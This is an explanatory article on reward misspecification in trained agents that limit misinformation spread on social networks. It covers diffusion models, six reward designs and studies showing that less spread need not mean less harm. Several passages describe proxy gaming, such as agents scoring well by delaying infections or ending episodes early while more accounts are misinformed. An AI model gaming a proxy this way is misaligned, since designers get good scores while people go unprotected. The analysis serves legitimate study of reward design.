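# Reward misspecification and proxy gaming in learned agents that limit the spread of information

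## How agents are trained to limit the spread of information

A containment agent chooses actions to limit the spread of a piece of information, such as a rumour or a false health claim, and has learned at least part of how to choose them from data or simulation. The agent might be a program that picks which accounts should receive a correction, a recommender (the software that ranks posts in a feed) that shows some posts to fewer people, or a language model that writes the correction. Designers train such an agent on something they can count, typically the number of accounts a rumour reaches. They want to reduce harm, but harm is much harder to measure, so an agent can do well on the count while the harm stays the same or grows.

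### How a rumour moves through a network

Researchers usually represent a social network as accounts and links, where a link from one account to another means that the second can receive the first's posts. A diffusion model is a rule for how information passes along those links. One of the most widely studied is the independent cascade, which Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) adopted in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* from marketing research by Goldenberg, Libai and Muller. In this model, an account that has just received a rumour gets one chance to pass it to each linked account that does not have it yet. Each link has a fixed probability of passing the rumour on, regardless of what happened earlier. The process stops when a step spreads the rumour to no new accounts.

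Take six accounts, A to F. A links to B and C, B links to D, C links to D and E, and E links to F. Every link has probability 0.5, and A starts with the rumour. One run might go like this:

1. A tries B and C. The attempt on B fails and the attempt on C succeeds.
2. C tries D and E. D escapes, E does not.
3. E tries F and fails. Nobody new holds the rumour, so the run is over.

A, C and E now hold the rumour, so the infection rate (the share of accounts in the network that hold or pass on the unwanted information) is three in six, or 50 per cent. The result varies between runs, so the average is what matters. B and C each catch the rumour with probability 0.5. It can reach D by two routes, each with probability 0.25, so D's chance of catching it is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. E's chance is 0.25 and F's is 0.125. Counting A as 1 and adding these probabilities gives an expected spread of about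 2.8 accounts.

Nobody can compute that sum exactly for a network with more than a few hundred links, so researchers estimate it by simulation. Kempe and colleagues showed that it makes no difference whether the coin for each link is flipped during the cascade or before it. A program can therefore flip every coin at the start, delete the links that failed, count the accounts that A can still reach, and repeat until the average count settles.

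Other diffusion models use different rules. In the linear threshold model, an account adopts the rumour once the combined influence of neighbours who have adopted it reaches a threshold. Epidemic models let accounts recover, and opinion models replace the yes-or-no state with a number that drifts towards the neighbours' numbers. In the independent cascade, an account either has the rumour or doesn't, so the model does not distinguish between someone who believed a claim and someone who reposted it to mock it.

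### The containment problem

The containment problem starts from a network, some misinformed accounts and an action budget, meaning how many accounts, links or posts the agent may act on per step. The task is to choose actions that keep the rumour small. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Influence Minimization via Blocking Strategies*, state a one-shot version in which all the blocking happens at the start. Write σ(B) for the expected spread that remains once the agent has blocked a set B of accounts. With misinformed accounts S and a budget b, the problem is

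$$\min_{B}\ \sigma(B) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |B| \le b \ \text{ and } \ B \cap S = \varnothing,$$

that is, to pick at most b accounts, none of them already misinformed, whose removal leaves the smallest expected spread.

With a budget of one in the six-account network, blocking C lowers the expected spread from about 2.8 to 1.75, because every route to E and F runs through C. Blocking B leaves it at 2.13, and blocking F leaves it at 2.69. The differences can be much larger. In a nine-account example from Xie and colleagues, the expected spread is 7.66. Blocking the one well-placed account lowers it to 3, while blocking a badly chosen one lowers it only to 6.66 and cutting the single best link lowers it only to 6.55.

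*Efficient Influence Minimization via Node Blocking* (2024) sorts the actions in the research literature into blocking accounts, blocking links and spreading positive information. Platforms can also change a post's ranking or add context to it, which makes the working list somewhat longer:

- Blocking or informing an account. A blocked account drops out of the network. Muppasani, Nag and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Planning Strategies for Dynamic Opinion Networks*, use a gentler version in which a trusted source sends accurate information to a chosen account. Once convinced, that account stops passing the rumour on, though it does not pass on the correction either.
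- Cutting links. Su, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Rumor Mitigation in Social Media Platforms with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remove 10 per cent of the links in a network while leaving each user at least 60 per cent of theirs, on the reasoning that users will hardly notice.
- Spreading a correction. The agent plants a competing message at selected accounts and lets it travel.
- Ranking posts lower, so that fewer people see them.
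- Attaching a note. X does this with Community Notes, which shows a correction under a post when raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

The budget usually limits how many times the agent acts. It accounts much less for how badly each action affects people, even though a suspended user loses much more than one who receives a message.

### Why exhaustive search gives out

The obvious method is to try every possible set of accounts, simulate the rumour for each and keep the best. In the six-account network, there are five sets to try with a budget of one and ten with a budget of two. Muppasani and colleagues tested their agents on networks of up to 2,000 accounts. At that size, with one account misinformed and a budget of five, there are about 265 trillion sets, and the agent must choose again at the next step. The researchers used brute force on small networks to label the best accounts,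 then used those labels to train a classifier. They say they turned to reinforcement learning because labelling larger networks this way takes too much computation.

The greedy method picks the single best account to block, then the best one to add to it, and so on. Kempe and colleagues proved that, for the opposite problem of spreading a message as widely as possible, this method always achieves at least about 63 per cent of the best possible spread. Xie and colleagues show that the property behind this guarantee fails for blocking under the independent cascade model. They also report that the older greedy methods needed more than three days on a network of about 7,000 accounts and 103,000 links, by which time most rumours have finished spreading.

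But their own greedy algorithm is over a thousand times faster and handles networks with millions of accounts and links. The slowness of search is therefore a weaker argument for learning than papers on trained agents tend to imply. A better argument is that most of the simulation happens during training, before the rumour starts, and that one trained agent can be used on many networks. Muppasani and colleagues trained their agent on networks of 10 accounts and then ran it on the one with 2,000.

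### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and numerical feedback. In the earlier example of six accounts, the agent can inform one account before each step of the rumour. For simplicity, we assume that every attempt to pass the rumour on succeeds.

The state is the situation the agent observes. At the start, A is misinformed and the other accounts are neutral. B and C are candidate nodes, meaning they are next to a misinformed account and could be misinformed at the next step. The agent takes an action by informing C, and the rumour spreads to B. The agent then receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. In this example the reward is −1 for each newly misinformed account, so the agent receives −1. In the new state, D is the only candidate node. The agent informs D, no other account is misinformed, the reward is 0 and the episode ends. The return,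 which is the total reward over the episode, is −1. If the agent had informed B first, the rumour would have spread to C and exposed two more accounts. The agent's budget would have protected only one of them, so the return would have been −2.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A person could write one by hand, such as "Inform the candidate node with the most links to neutral accounts", which picks C. Training produces such a rule from experience. In the method of Muppasani and colleagues, a neural network takes in a state and outputs one number, an estimate of the return still to come. The agent plays many episodes on randomly generated networks, sometimes acting at random to explore more possibilities. Training compares the estimate for each state with the reward that followed plus the estimate for the next state, and adjusts the network to shrink the gap. If the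 estimate for the opening state above was −2, and the agent then collected −1 and arrived at a state with an estimate of 0, the opening estimate moves up towards −1. As the estimates improve, the agent favours actions that lead to states with high estimates.

This procedure adjusts the agent towards whatever raises the return, so harm, like anything else the designers care about, affects training only if the reward accounts for it.

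### Proxy reward and true objective

The agent is trained on a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its designers want. In the six-account network, the proxy reward is the number of newly misinformed accounts.

The true objective is what the designers want to achieve, which here is to reduce harm while keeping the drawbacks acceptable. It depends on what people do after reading the rumour and on what users lose when they are wrongly blocked, but the count includes neither.

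Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective, whether or not an agent exploits it. Suppose one account belongs to a pharmacist whom hundreds of people ask for advice, and four others are automated accounts that no person follows. A reward that deducts one point for each account the information reaches is misspecified because it gives the pharmacist's account the same weight as an automated one.

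Proxy gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring higher on the proxy reward while doing worse on the true objective. The agent that informed C first scored −1, but the rumour reached the pharmacist. If it had informed B first, it would have scored −2, but the rumour would have misinformed only automated accounts.

### From influence blocking to live systems

The research began in marketing, where Kempe and colleagues wanted to know which few customers should get a free sample to set off the largest cascade of purchases. Others then studied how to limit such cascades. In 2008, Kimura, Saito and Motoda published a method for blocking links, which Su and colleagues still use as a baseline. *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, by Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi, appeared around 2011 and is the work that later papers cite most readily. Its examples were false reports on Twitter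 during the Fort Hood shooting and the swine flu scare.

Budak and colleagues extended the independent cascade model to two competing campaigns. The false campaign starts first, and after a delay someone detects it and seeds a correction at a limited number of accounts. An account that receives both messages at the same step adopts the correction, and accounts never switch sides. Finding the best accounts to seed is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) even if people always accept the correction, but in that case the greedy method keeps its approximation guarantee. On regional Facebook networks, heuristics that need less computation mostly did about as well as the greedy method.

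Budak and colleagues considered making sure that the false campaign ended by a deadline, but chose instead to minimise the number of people who end up adopting it, because this more closely matched the goal of limiting its impact. Nobody was training an agent yet, but the researchers already had to choose a number to represent harm.

Farajtabar, Yang and colleagues (2017) took the step to reinforcement learning in *Fake News Mitigation via Point Process Based Intervention*. They replaced the one-shot cascade with a Hawkes process, a model in which each account posts at some base rate and every post temporarily raises the rate at which connected accounts post. False news and true news each follow such a process. At each stage, the agent raises the base rate at which certain accounts post true news, within that stage's budget. Its state summarises recent posting of both kinds, and its reward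 depends on exposures, where one exposure is one person seeing one item once. Later rewards count for less. In the simulations, each stage has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so a reward ten stages away counts for about 3 per cent of its undiscounted value.

In simulated networks of 300 accounts, the trained policy earned roughly 20 per cent more reward than random spending of the same budget. Farajtabar and colleagues then tried it on a network of 1,894 real Twitter users, where it again beat the alternatives. Two of the researchers' accounts played the source of fake news and three played the mitigators, but all five posted about machine learning. The live experiment therefore tested whether the agent could time its posts well, not whether true news changes the minds of people who have read a false story. Success was also measured by the reward itself, so a flaw in the reward would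 not have shown up in the results.

Later work, such as the simulation in *Bellman Meets Hawkes* (2022), also treats the platform as the agent and its users as the environment. Most containment agents in 2026 research are still planners that act in simulation, often on maps of real networks. Su and colleagues' link-cutting agent reduced the spread of simulated rumours by 31 to 37 per cent on network data from Twitter and Facebook. In *Integration of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Agent-based Simulation to Explore Strategies* (2026), Lomasto, Camoia and colleagues give their agent more options. It can warn users about a story, show them true news repeatedly, hold certain well-connected accounts to the true opinion, or just watch.

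Controllers of recommender systems change users' feeds without changing the network. The controller in *Learning to Control Misinformation* (Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale, 2025) penalises emotionally extreme posts, because false statements in the paper's data are on average more emotional than true ones. In a simulation with 100 users, this cut the share of false items by up to 76 per cent. The controller computes each recommendation by solving an optimisation problem, and the learned component is the language model that scores each post's emotional tone.

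Language models that write corrections are the furthest along in practical use, since they already run on a live platform. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface through which AI systems propose notes on X, while human raters decide which ones the public sees. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* counts how many published notes come from these systems. According to one of the outlet's headlines, eight bots write half of them.

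## What containment agents are rewarded for

Most containment agents learn from some version of the infection rate, but designers turn it into a reward in different ways. They can penalise the agent for the rumour's current size, its growth, the number of accounts at risk or the time the rumour takes to die out. Muppasani and colleagues note that earlier papers typically studied one reward each. In 2024 they trained the same kind of agent on six rewards and found that the choice can make a large difference and that its effect is hard to predict.

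### Six rewards for one task

The six rewards, R0 to R5, all apply to the set-up described earlier, in which an episode ends when no candidate nodes remain.

| Reward | Formula | What raises it | What the designer must observe to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | −(change in infection rate) | Fewer new infections | Every account, before and after the step |
| R1 | −(number of candidate nodes) | Fewer accounts at immediate risk | The neighbours of misinformed accounts |
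| R2 | R0 + R1 | Both of the above | Every account |
| R3 | 1 − (steps taken ÷ step limit), at the end only | An early finish | A clock, and whether the rumour has stopped |
| R4 | −(infection rate) | A low infection rate at every step | Every account |
| R5 | R1 at each step, then −(steps taken ÷ step limit) at the end | Few accounts at risk and an early finish | The neighbours of misinformed accounts, and a clock |

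In the earlier six-account example, informing C first left D as the only candidate node, while informing B first would have left both D and E. R1 scores these choices −1 and −2, so the agent learns immediately that informing C was better. R0 and R4 score them equally, because the rumour spreads to exactly one account either way. An agent trained on R0 or R4 has to learn the difference from what happens later.

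R2 and R5 each add together quantities of very different sizes, so in practice they are close to copies of R1. The number of candidate nodes is a whole number, while the change in the infection rate and the fraction of time used never exceed 1. One extra candidate node lowers an R2 agent's reward more than a rumour spreading to every remaining account in a single step.

In their conference slides, Muppasani and colleagues recommend R1 when only part of a network is visible, because R4 requires knowing the state of every account. But an agent trained on R1 needs as much information to act as one trained on R4. Its inputs include each account's opinion and distance from the nearest misinformed account, which nobody can supply without a map of the whole network. R1's lower information requirement would matter only for an agent that kept learning on a live platform, since a simulator already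 holds the state of every account.

### What the rewards add up to over an episode

An agent learns to maximise its return, so the total matters more than the score at any one step. For R0, the total is simple. Write $I_t$ for the infection rate after step $t$ and $T$ for the last step. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_0(t) = (I_0 - I_1) + (I_1 - I_2) + \dots + (I_{T-1} - I_T) = I_0 - I_T.$$

The intermediate infection rates cancel, so the sum equals the initial rate minus the final one. Because the agent can't change the initial rate, maximising R0 means minimising the share of accounts misinformed at the end.

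This works only if every step counts equally. It works for Muppasani and colleagues' agents because their training procedure adds each reward to the estimated value of the next state without discounting that value. It would fail under the weighting that Farajtabar and colleagues used, where each stage counts 0.7 times as much as the one before. Delaying an infection by two stages would then multiply its penalty by 0.49, so the agent could raise its return by postponing infections without preventing them.

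R1 also adds up to something close to the final outcome, at least in the simplest version of the simulation. There, each node is a candidate at most once, for one step, before either the agent informs it or the rumour infects it. The total number of candidates over an episode is therefore the number of nodes the agent informed plus the number the rumour newly infected. (R1 omits the candidates present at the start, but their number is the same for every policy.) Lowering this total usually lowers the infection rate, but R1 penalizes protecting a node as much as losing one. In a network of 100 nodes, a policy that loses 90 and informs 10 gets the same return as a policy that loses 40 and informs 60.

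R3 and R4 can even favour the worse outcome. In an invented example, the infection rate starts at 0.10 and an episode can last at most 10 steps. Under policy A, the rate rises to 0.50 and then to 0.90, where the rumour stops spreading for lack of new targets. Policy B slows the spread, and the rate rises over eight steps to 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.37, 0.39 and finally 0.40.

| | Steps | Final infection rate | R0 return | R3 return | R4 return |
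|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 0.90 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| Policy B | 8 | 0.40 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −2.4 |

Policy B has the higher return under R0, but policy A has the higher return under R3 and R4, even though it misinforms more than twice as many accounts. This happens because an episode ends when the rumour has no candidate nodes left, either because the agent has contained it or because there is nobody left to infect. R3 gives the same credit for both outcomes. R4 penalises policy A's rate of 0.90 only once, because the episode then ends, but penalises policy B's much lower rates eight times. If the penalties had continued to step 10, the R4 returns would have been −8.6 for A and −3.2 for B.

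### What the trained agents did

Muppasani and colleagues then ran the trained agents on larger networks. The table shows the average share of accounts that were misinformed. The Karate Club network is a standard map of friendships among 34 members of a club, and the email network has 300 accounts. In both, each of 100 runs began with one misinformed account. The synthetic networks have 50 accounts, and one to three of them start out misinformed.

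| Reward | Karate Club, budget 1 | Karate Club, budget 3 | Email, budget 1 | Email, budget 3 | Synthetic, budget 1 | Synthetic, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 0.858 | 0.276 | 0.395 | 0.251 | 0.248 | 0.060 |
| R1 | 0.528 | 0.164 | 0.315 | 0.099 | 0.161 | 0.060 |
| R2 | 0.528 | 0.164 | 0.317 | 0.106 | 0.161 | 0.060 |
| R3 | 0.847 | 0.256 | 0.376 | 0.184 | 0.296 | 0.060 |
| R4 | 0.533 | 0.158 | 0.318 | 0.097 | 0.159 | 0.060 |
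| R5 | 0.528 | 0.164 | 0.316 | 0.099 | 0.161 | 0.060 |

R3 did about as badly as the invented example would suggest. On the Karate Club network with a budget of 1, the rumour reached 85 per cent of accounts with the R3 agent, against 53 per cent with the R1 agent. In an example Muppasani and colleagues show on one small network, the R1 agent took more steps than the R3 agent but left fewer accounts misinformed.

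R4's flaw didn't show up in the results. Its agent did about as well as R1's everywhere in the table, and slightly better in several columns. A reward that can favour a bad policy does damage only if such a policy is available in the network and training finds it. The invented example assumes that an agent can let the rumour spread through the network so quickly that the speed outweighs the high infection rates along the way, and that may rarely have been possible here.

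The surprise is R0. Its best possible policy minimises the final infection rate, yet on the Karate Club network its agent did worse than any other. One account in 34 starts out misinformed, or about 0.03, so the R0 agent's average return was about 0.03 − 0.858, or −0.83. R0 would have scored the R1 agent's runs at −0.50. In other words, the R0 agent lost at its own task to an agent trained on something else. The reward can't be to blame for that, because a much better policy by R0's own standard existed and training failed to find it. (This assumes that the published figures are final infection rates. Muppasani and colleagues define the measure as misinformed accounts divided by all accounts "at a given timestep", and the synthetic results fit the last one.)

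It is less clear why R0 was hard to learn from. Unlike R1, R0 gives no immediate feedback on which account was the better choice, but neither does R4, which worked well. R0 and R3 both have episode totals that never exceed 1 in absolute value, so good and bad choices differ by small amounts. No experiment in the paper tests whether this made R0 hard to learn from.

A poor result is weak evidence of a poor reward unless someone also checks how well the agent did on the reward itself. Muppasani and colleagues' supervised classifier aimed directly at low infection, yet with a budget of 1 it left 30 per cent of the synthetic networks misinformed, more than any of the six rewards did. *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (2025) compares five rewards for an agent that moves through a simulated disease outbreak and tries to avoid infection. Rewarding distance from the nearest infected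 person led to significantly shorter episodes than the paper's baseline reward did. The paper suggests that such an agent may settle for keeping a set distance from whoever is infected at the moment, which brings high reward immediately but low reward later.

The differences between the rewards also depend on the budget. On the synthetic networks, they nearly vanish at a budget of 3. These networks start with four candidate nodes, so the agent can inform all but one of them in the first step, which leaves little room for mistakes. On the Karate Club and email networks, a budget of 3 is still limiting, and the differences remain large.

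Muppasani and colleagues even found settings in which R3 gave the lowest infection rates of all. In these settings, they used a different neural network and trained it with a budget above 1 or with more than one account misinformed at the start. They explain that a larger budget lets the agent end the rumour in fewer steps, which is what R3 rewards. When the agent has enough resources to contain a rumour quickly, ending it sooner also tends to keep the outbreak small. R3 also takes less computation and requires no view of the network, so a designer with a large budget might reasonably choose it.

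All of these figures depend on where the researchers draw the line between misinformed and not. In the more realistic version of the simulation, opinions run from −1 to 1 and change gradually, and an account counts as a source of misinformation only below −0.95. An account that starts at 0 and has a trust level of 0.5 in a misinformed neighbour moves halfway towards −1 with each contact. After four contacts it stands at about −0.94 and still doesn't count, and it crosses the line on the fifth. With a budget of 1, the six rewards all gave final infection rates between 0.043 and 0.046 in this version, barely above the starting average of 0.04. The agents did contain the rumour, since the supervised classifier left 37 per cent misinformed under the same conditions, but the figures don't show how many people came to believe most of it.

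### Limits and prices

None of the six rewards penalizes the agent for acting, so it can inform accounts freely within its budget. Some designs presented as low-cost also lack such a penalty. For example, the reward for the link-cutting agent that Su and colleagues described in 2024 has no visible penalty for cutting links. A diagram in the published version shows the reward coming from a simulator that counts affected users, and the stated objective is the expected share of users whom the rumour reaches. Only fixed limits, in total and for each user, restrict how many links the agent can cut.

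Within those limits, the agent incurs no penalty for cutting a link, whether it joins close friends or is never used, so the agent has no reason to stop before it reaches the limit. In one simulated outbreak, it lowered the share of users ever affected from 83.6 to 23.7 per cent and the peak share spreading the rumour from 35.6 to 10.1 per cent. Su and colleagues do not report measuring whether users would notice the missing links.

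Pagan and colleagues set a price instead. Simplified to opinions on a single scale, their recommender chooses a post $u$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - u)^2 + \rho\, n\, u^2 e^{-\lambda a},$$

where $x_i$ is the opinion of user $i$, $n$ is the number of users and $a$ is the age of the post. The first part is small when posts match what users already think, and it stands in for engagement. The second part penalises emotionally extreme posts. The constant $\lambda$ sets how fast this penalty fades as a post gets older, and $\rho$ sets how much engagement the platform will give up to avoid extreme content.

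If the recommender looked only one step ahead, its best choice would be the average opinion divided by $1 + \rho e^{-\lambda a}$. With $\rho = 1$ and a brand-new post, the recommended content would be half as extreme as the average user. With $\rho = 0$, it would match the average user. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, unlike a cap on the number of actions. But it doesn't account for whether a post is true, so an accurate and angry report of a new scandal receives the full penalty.

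### Late rewards and shared credit

In the designs above, the agent usually gets a score soon after it acts, which becomes a problem when several actions affect the same people. *Harnessing Network Effect for Fake News Mitigation* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent to pick debunkers, users who post true news to counter a false story. The agent picks one at each stage until its budget runs out. Each debunker keeps posting for some time, less and less often, so their effects overlap.

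In the simulation, a user can accept the true story only after receiving more true items than false ones. Suppose a user has received one false item. Debunker X posts a true item, which evens the count but doesn't change the user's mind. Debunker Y then posts another, and the user changes their mind. A reward based on immediate change would give Y all the credit and X none, even though both posts were needed. If they had posted in the opposite order, X would have received all the credit.

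Xu and colleagues argue that earlier work, including that of Farajtabar and colleagues, overlooked this by assuming that the agent can see the effect of one stage before the next begins. Their own agent receives a single reward, some time after the campaign has ended:

$$V = -\log(\text{share of users who believe the false story}).$$

Because the reward is logarithmic, the agent earns the same amount each time it halves the number of believers. In a network of 1,000 users, lowering that number from 20 to 10 earns 0.69, while lowering it from 500 to 400 earns only 0.22, even though ten times as many users stop believing. A designer who cares equally about each user would have to justify using the logarithm.

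Waiting until the end means that the reward covers the combined effect of all the debunkers, but it doesn't show the agent which of its choices helped. Xu and colleagues deal with this through self-imitation:

1. The agent runs many campaigns and keeps the ones with the highest rewards.
2. A second model learns to distinguish the choices in those campaigns from the agent's current choices.
3. The agent adjusts its policy until the two are hard to tell apart.
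4. A third model learns which choices are typical of bad campaigns, and the agent pays a penalty for making them.

The fourth step is needed because choices common in good campaigns may be just as common in bad ones. Without it, a debunker who achieves nothing but often appears alongside effective ones would look valuable. The agent also receives its earlier choices as input because it can't observe how actively each user is still posting. In tests on one synthetic and one real network, the method did better than standard self-imitation and earlier mitigation agents. However, it still assigns credit by association and can't determine what would have happened without a particular debunker.

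### What the 2026 systems reward

Newer systems have richer simulations, but their rewards still resemble R0 and R4. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network in which language models play the users and an agent controls how visible each user's posts are. The agent's reward for limiting misinformation is R0 applied to a single user over one round. It gets +1 if the user stops being misinformed, −1 if the user becomes misinformed and 0 if nothing changes.

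The learning method makes a large difference here. PolicySim uses a contextual bandit, which picks the action with the best predicted immediate reward, after adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It doesn't estimate later rewards. The rewards for each user would still telescope over time, but a bandit doesn't try to maximise that sum. An action that protects 50 people several rounds later earns nothing extra when the agent takes it. PolicySim also states that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the software raises the −1 for a newly misinformed user to 0 to fit that range, the agent receives no penalty for that user.

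In the test, Huang and colleagues had 20 per cent of users start by posting a false claim about a gun registry. With no intervention, 40 per cent of users ended up misinformed, compared with 24 per cent under PolicySim. A much simpler method, which usually repeats the action that has worked best so far and occasionally tries one at random, reached 26 per cent. The test used only one false claim, so a difference of two percentage points is little reason to prefer PolicySim.

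Huang and colleagues also trained PolicySim separately to encourage contact between users who disagree. The reward for this multiplies the distance between two users' stances by how strongly the recipient engages, with a deduction for toxic replies. The share of interactions between opposing sides rose from 4 to 56 per cent, and toxicity fell. But the average stance on anti-abortion legislation also moved from 0.01 to 0.38, on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The reward includes no term for such a shift, so the agent could change users' political views without a penalty.

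Lomasto and colleagues give their agent a bonus of 1 only when a combined measure of true and false news in the network improves or stays the same. The reward also rises by the size of any improvement and falls by the size of any decline. Leaving aside one further term, the agent earns 1 if the network holds steady, −0.01 if it worsens by 0.01 and −0.50 if it worsens by 0.50. The first hundredth of decline therefore lowers the reward about twice as much as the next 49 hundredths together. The agent also earns as much per step when false news stays at a high level as when it stays at a low level. Lomasto and colleagues use a different calculation when the agent repeats a warning or again forces well-connected accounts to hold the true opinion.

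The planner in *Breaking the Spatio-Temporal Mismatch* (2026), published in the journal *Information*, combines the level of infection with its growth. At each step it can isolate a few active accounts, and its reward is

$$r_t = -\frac{|I_t|}{N} - \rho \cdot \mathbf{1}(t \in T_{\text{event}}) \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{d|I_t|}{dt}\right).$$

Here $|I_t|$ is the number of misinformed accounts and $N$ is the size of the network. The first term is R4. The second penalizes the agent for each new infection, but only during a breaking news event, when rumours in the simulation spread up to three times faster. The paper argues that penalizing growth will push the agent to act before the event begins.

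The two terms use different units, as in R2. In a network of 400 accounts, the first term gives a penalty of 0.0025 per step for each misinformed account. If $\rho$ were 1, an account that became misinformed during the event would add a penalty 400 times as large at that moment. An agent can avoid this larger penalty by preventing the infection or by letting it happen before the event starts. Letting it happen early is risky, because accounts that are already misinformed can spread the rumour once the event begins, and the published results show no sign that the agent did this. Infections stayed low throughout, with a peak 93.2 per cent below the peak without intervention. A simple rule that isolates the best-connected active accounts did slightly better, at 94.5 per cent, but it requires perfect knowledge of which accounts are active.

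The agent learned to act early. Before the event, it used 38 per cent of its budget on automated accounts, while a version without information about time used 1 per cent. Acting early changed which accounts the agent isolated and when, but total infection over the whole run was the same for both versions. The paper treats total infection as social harm, although it measures only spread. The paper attributes the early action to the penalty on growth, but both versions trained with that penalty, and none of the comparisons removes it.

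## Why less spread is not the same as less harm

R0, R4 and most of the later rewards score an agent by how many accounts a rumour reaches. The harm a rumour does depends on that number, but also on how the rumour changes what people believe or do, and on how bad those changes are. One way to write this is

$$H = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} n_{ij}\, e_{ij}\, s_{ij}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times person $j$ is exposed to item $i$. The effect $e_{ij}$ is how much one exposure changes that person's beliefs or behaviour, and the severity $s_{ij}$ is how bad that change is. The sum covers every item and every person.

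The infection rate is a rough measure of exposure alone. It records a yes or no for each account, so someone who saw a rumour twenty times counts the same as someone who saw it once. It omits effect and severity, which amounts to assuming that they are equal for every item and every person.

Suppose an agent can stop only one of two rumours. The first, which falsely says that an actor has died, would reach 10,000 people and convince half of them for a day. The second, which says that drinking bleach cures an infection, would reach 500 people, and one in a hundred would try it. If being wrong about the actor for a day has a severity of 1 and drinking bleach has a severity of 10,000, the actor rumour would do 10,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 5,000 units of harm and the bleach rumour 500 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 50,000. An agent trained to minimise the infection rate would stop the actor rumour because it would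 reach twenty times as many people, leaving 91 per cent of the combined harm. This result depends on the severities, and if drinking bleach had a severity below 1,000, stopping the actor rumour would prevent more harm.

The simplified formula assumes that every exposure to an item adds the same amount, but in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, a post can have no visible effect until a second one arrives. The formula also leaves out conversation, although people who never saw a rumour online can hear it from a friend who did.

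### Flagged falsehoods and unflagged headlines

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) examined how far misinformation on Facebook explained low uptake of the COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. They estimated exposure and effect separately for thousands of real items, and their survey experiments involved 18,725 people in total.

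MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method:

1. The researchers showed participants headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories, some of them known misinformation and some from mainstream outlets, and tested how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated.
2. Other participants rated the same headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. Only one quality reliably predicted a headline's effect, which was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health.
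3. Using crowd ratings and a language-processing model, the researchers predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook from January to March 2021.
4. They combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users had seen the link.

Facebook links about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine. But the flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 per cent, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. The unflagged sceptical stories received hundreds of millions. Averaged over the platform's roughly 233 million US users, the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points and the unflagged sceptical ones by 2.28 points, about 46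 times as much. The most-viewed link, a mainstream newspaper's story about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

If a containment agent trained to minimise views of flagged links eliminated those views entirely, its metric would improve by 100 per cent. The estimated loss in vaccination intentions would fall from 2.33 points to 2.28, or by about 2 per cent. Reducing the effect of the unflagged sceptical stories by a little over 2 per cent would achieve the same.

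Acting against flagged links may still be worthwhile. Facebook already reduced the distribution of links that fact-checkers had rated false, which may partly explain why so few people saw them. The 2 per cent is therefore the gain from doing more of the same, and these figures don't measure how much damage the existing measures had prevented.

The estimates also depend on several extrapolations. Survey participants read the headline, whereas Facebook users scroll past many of the posts that count as viewed. If attention is lower on Facebook, both totals are too high, although the ratio between them might change little. The data covered only links, so they exclude false claims in comments or home-made videos. The intention to get vaccinated is a surrogate outcome, an early and measurable result that stands in for a later one. An effect of 2.28 percentage points across 233 million users is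 equivalent to about 5.3 million people changing their minds, but in an exploratory analysis Allen and colleagues estimated that up to 3 million vaccinations were lost.

Even with those doubts, the gap is 46-fold, so the conclusion would reverse only if the estimated ratio between the two kinds of content were wrong by a factor of 46. An error that scaled both estimates equally would not affect the conclusion.

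### Fewer bad posts, same opinions

Allen and colleagues used surveys to predict the effect of exposures. A more direct test is to remove exposures from real feeds and see whether people's opinions change. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook around the 2020 US election, in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*. For three months, a random group of consenting users saw no reshared posts. Posts spread from account to account through resharing, so this was about as drastic as containment can be for a single feed.

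The users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. An agent rewarded for reducing exposure to untrustworthy sources would have scored well, even though the intervention did measurable harm and had no measurable benefit. Guess and colleagues detected no change in political beliefs or opinions, and the users knew less about the news, by about 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). In a news item from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Guess said that ranking and virality substantially shape what people see on the platforms, but that there is "limited evidence" of effects on their politics elsewhere.

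Critics have raised several objections to reading this as proof that reshares are harmless. The most basic is that the experiment changed one user's feed but not the feeds of that user's friends. If the friends still read a false story and repeated it over dinner, the user heard it anyway. Removing reshares for everyone would stop both routes, and might also change what publishers write.

Three months is also short compared with the years over which people form political opinions, and the participants answered the main survey about six weeks in. Hostility towards the opposing party, which political scientists call affective polarization, rose in the United States by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. At that pace, it rises by about 0.003 standard deviations in six weeks. The smallest effect the experiment could detect was about 0.03 standard deviations. So even if reshares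 had caused the entire national increase, and removing them had stopped it at once, the change would have been about a tenth of that size.

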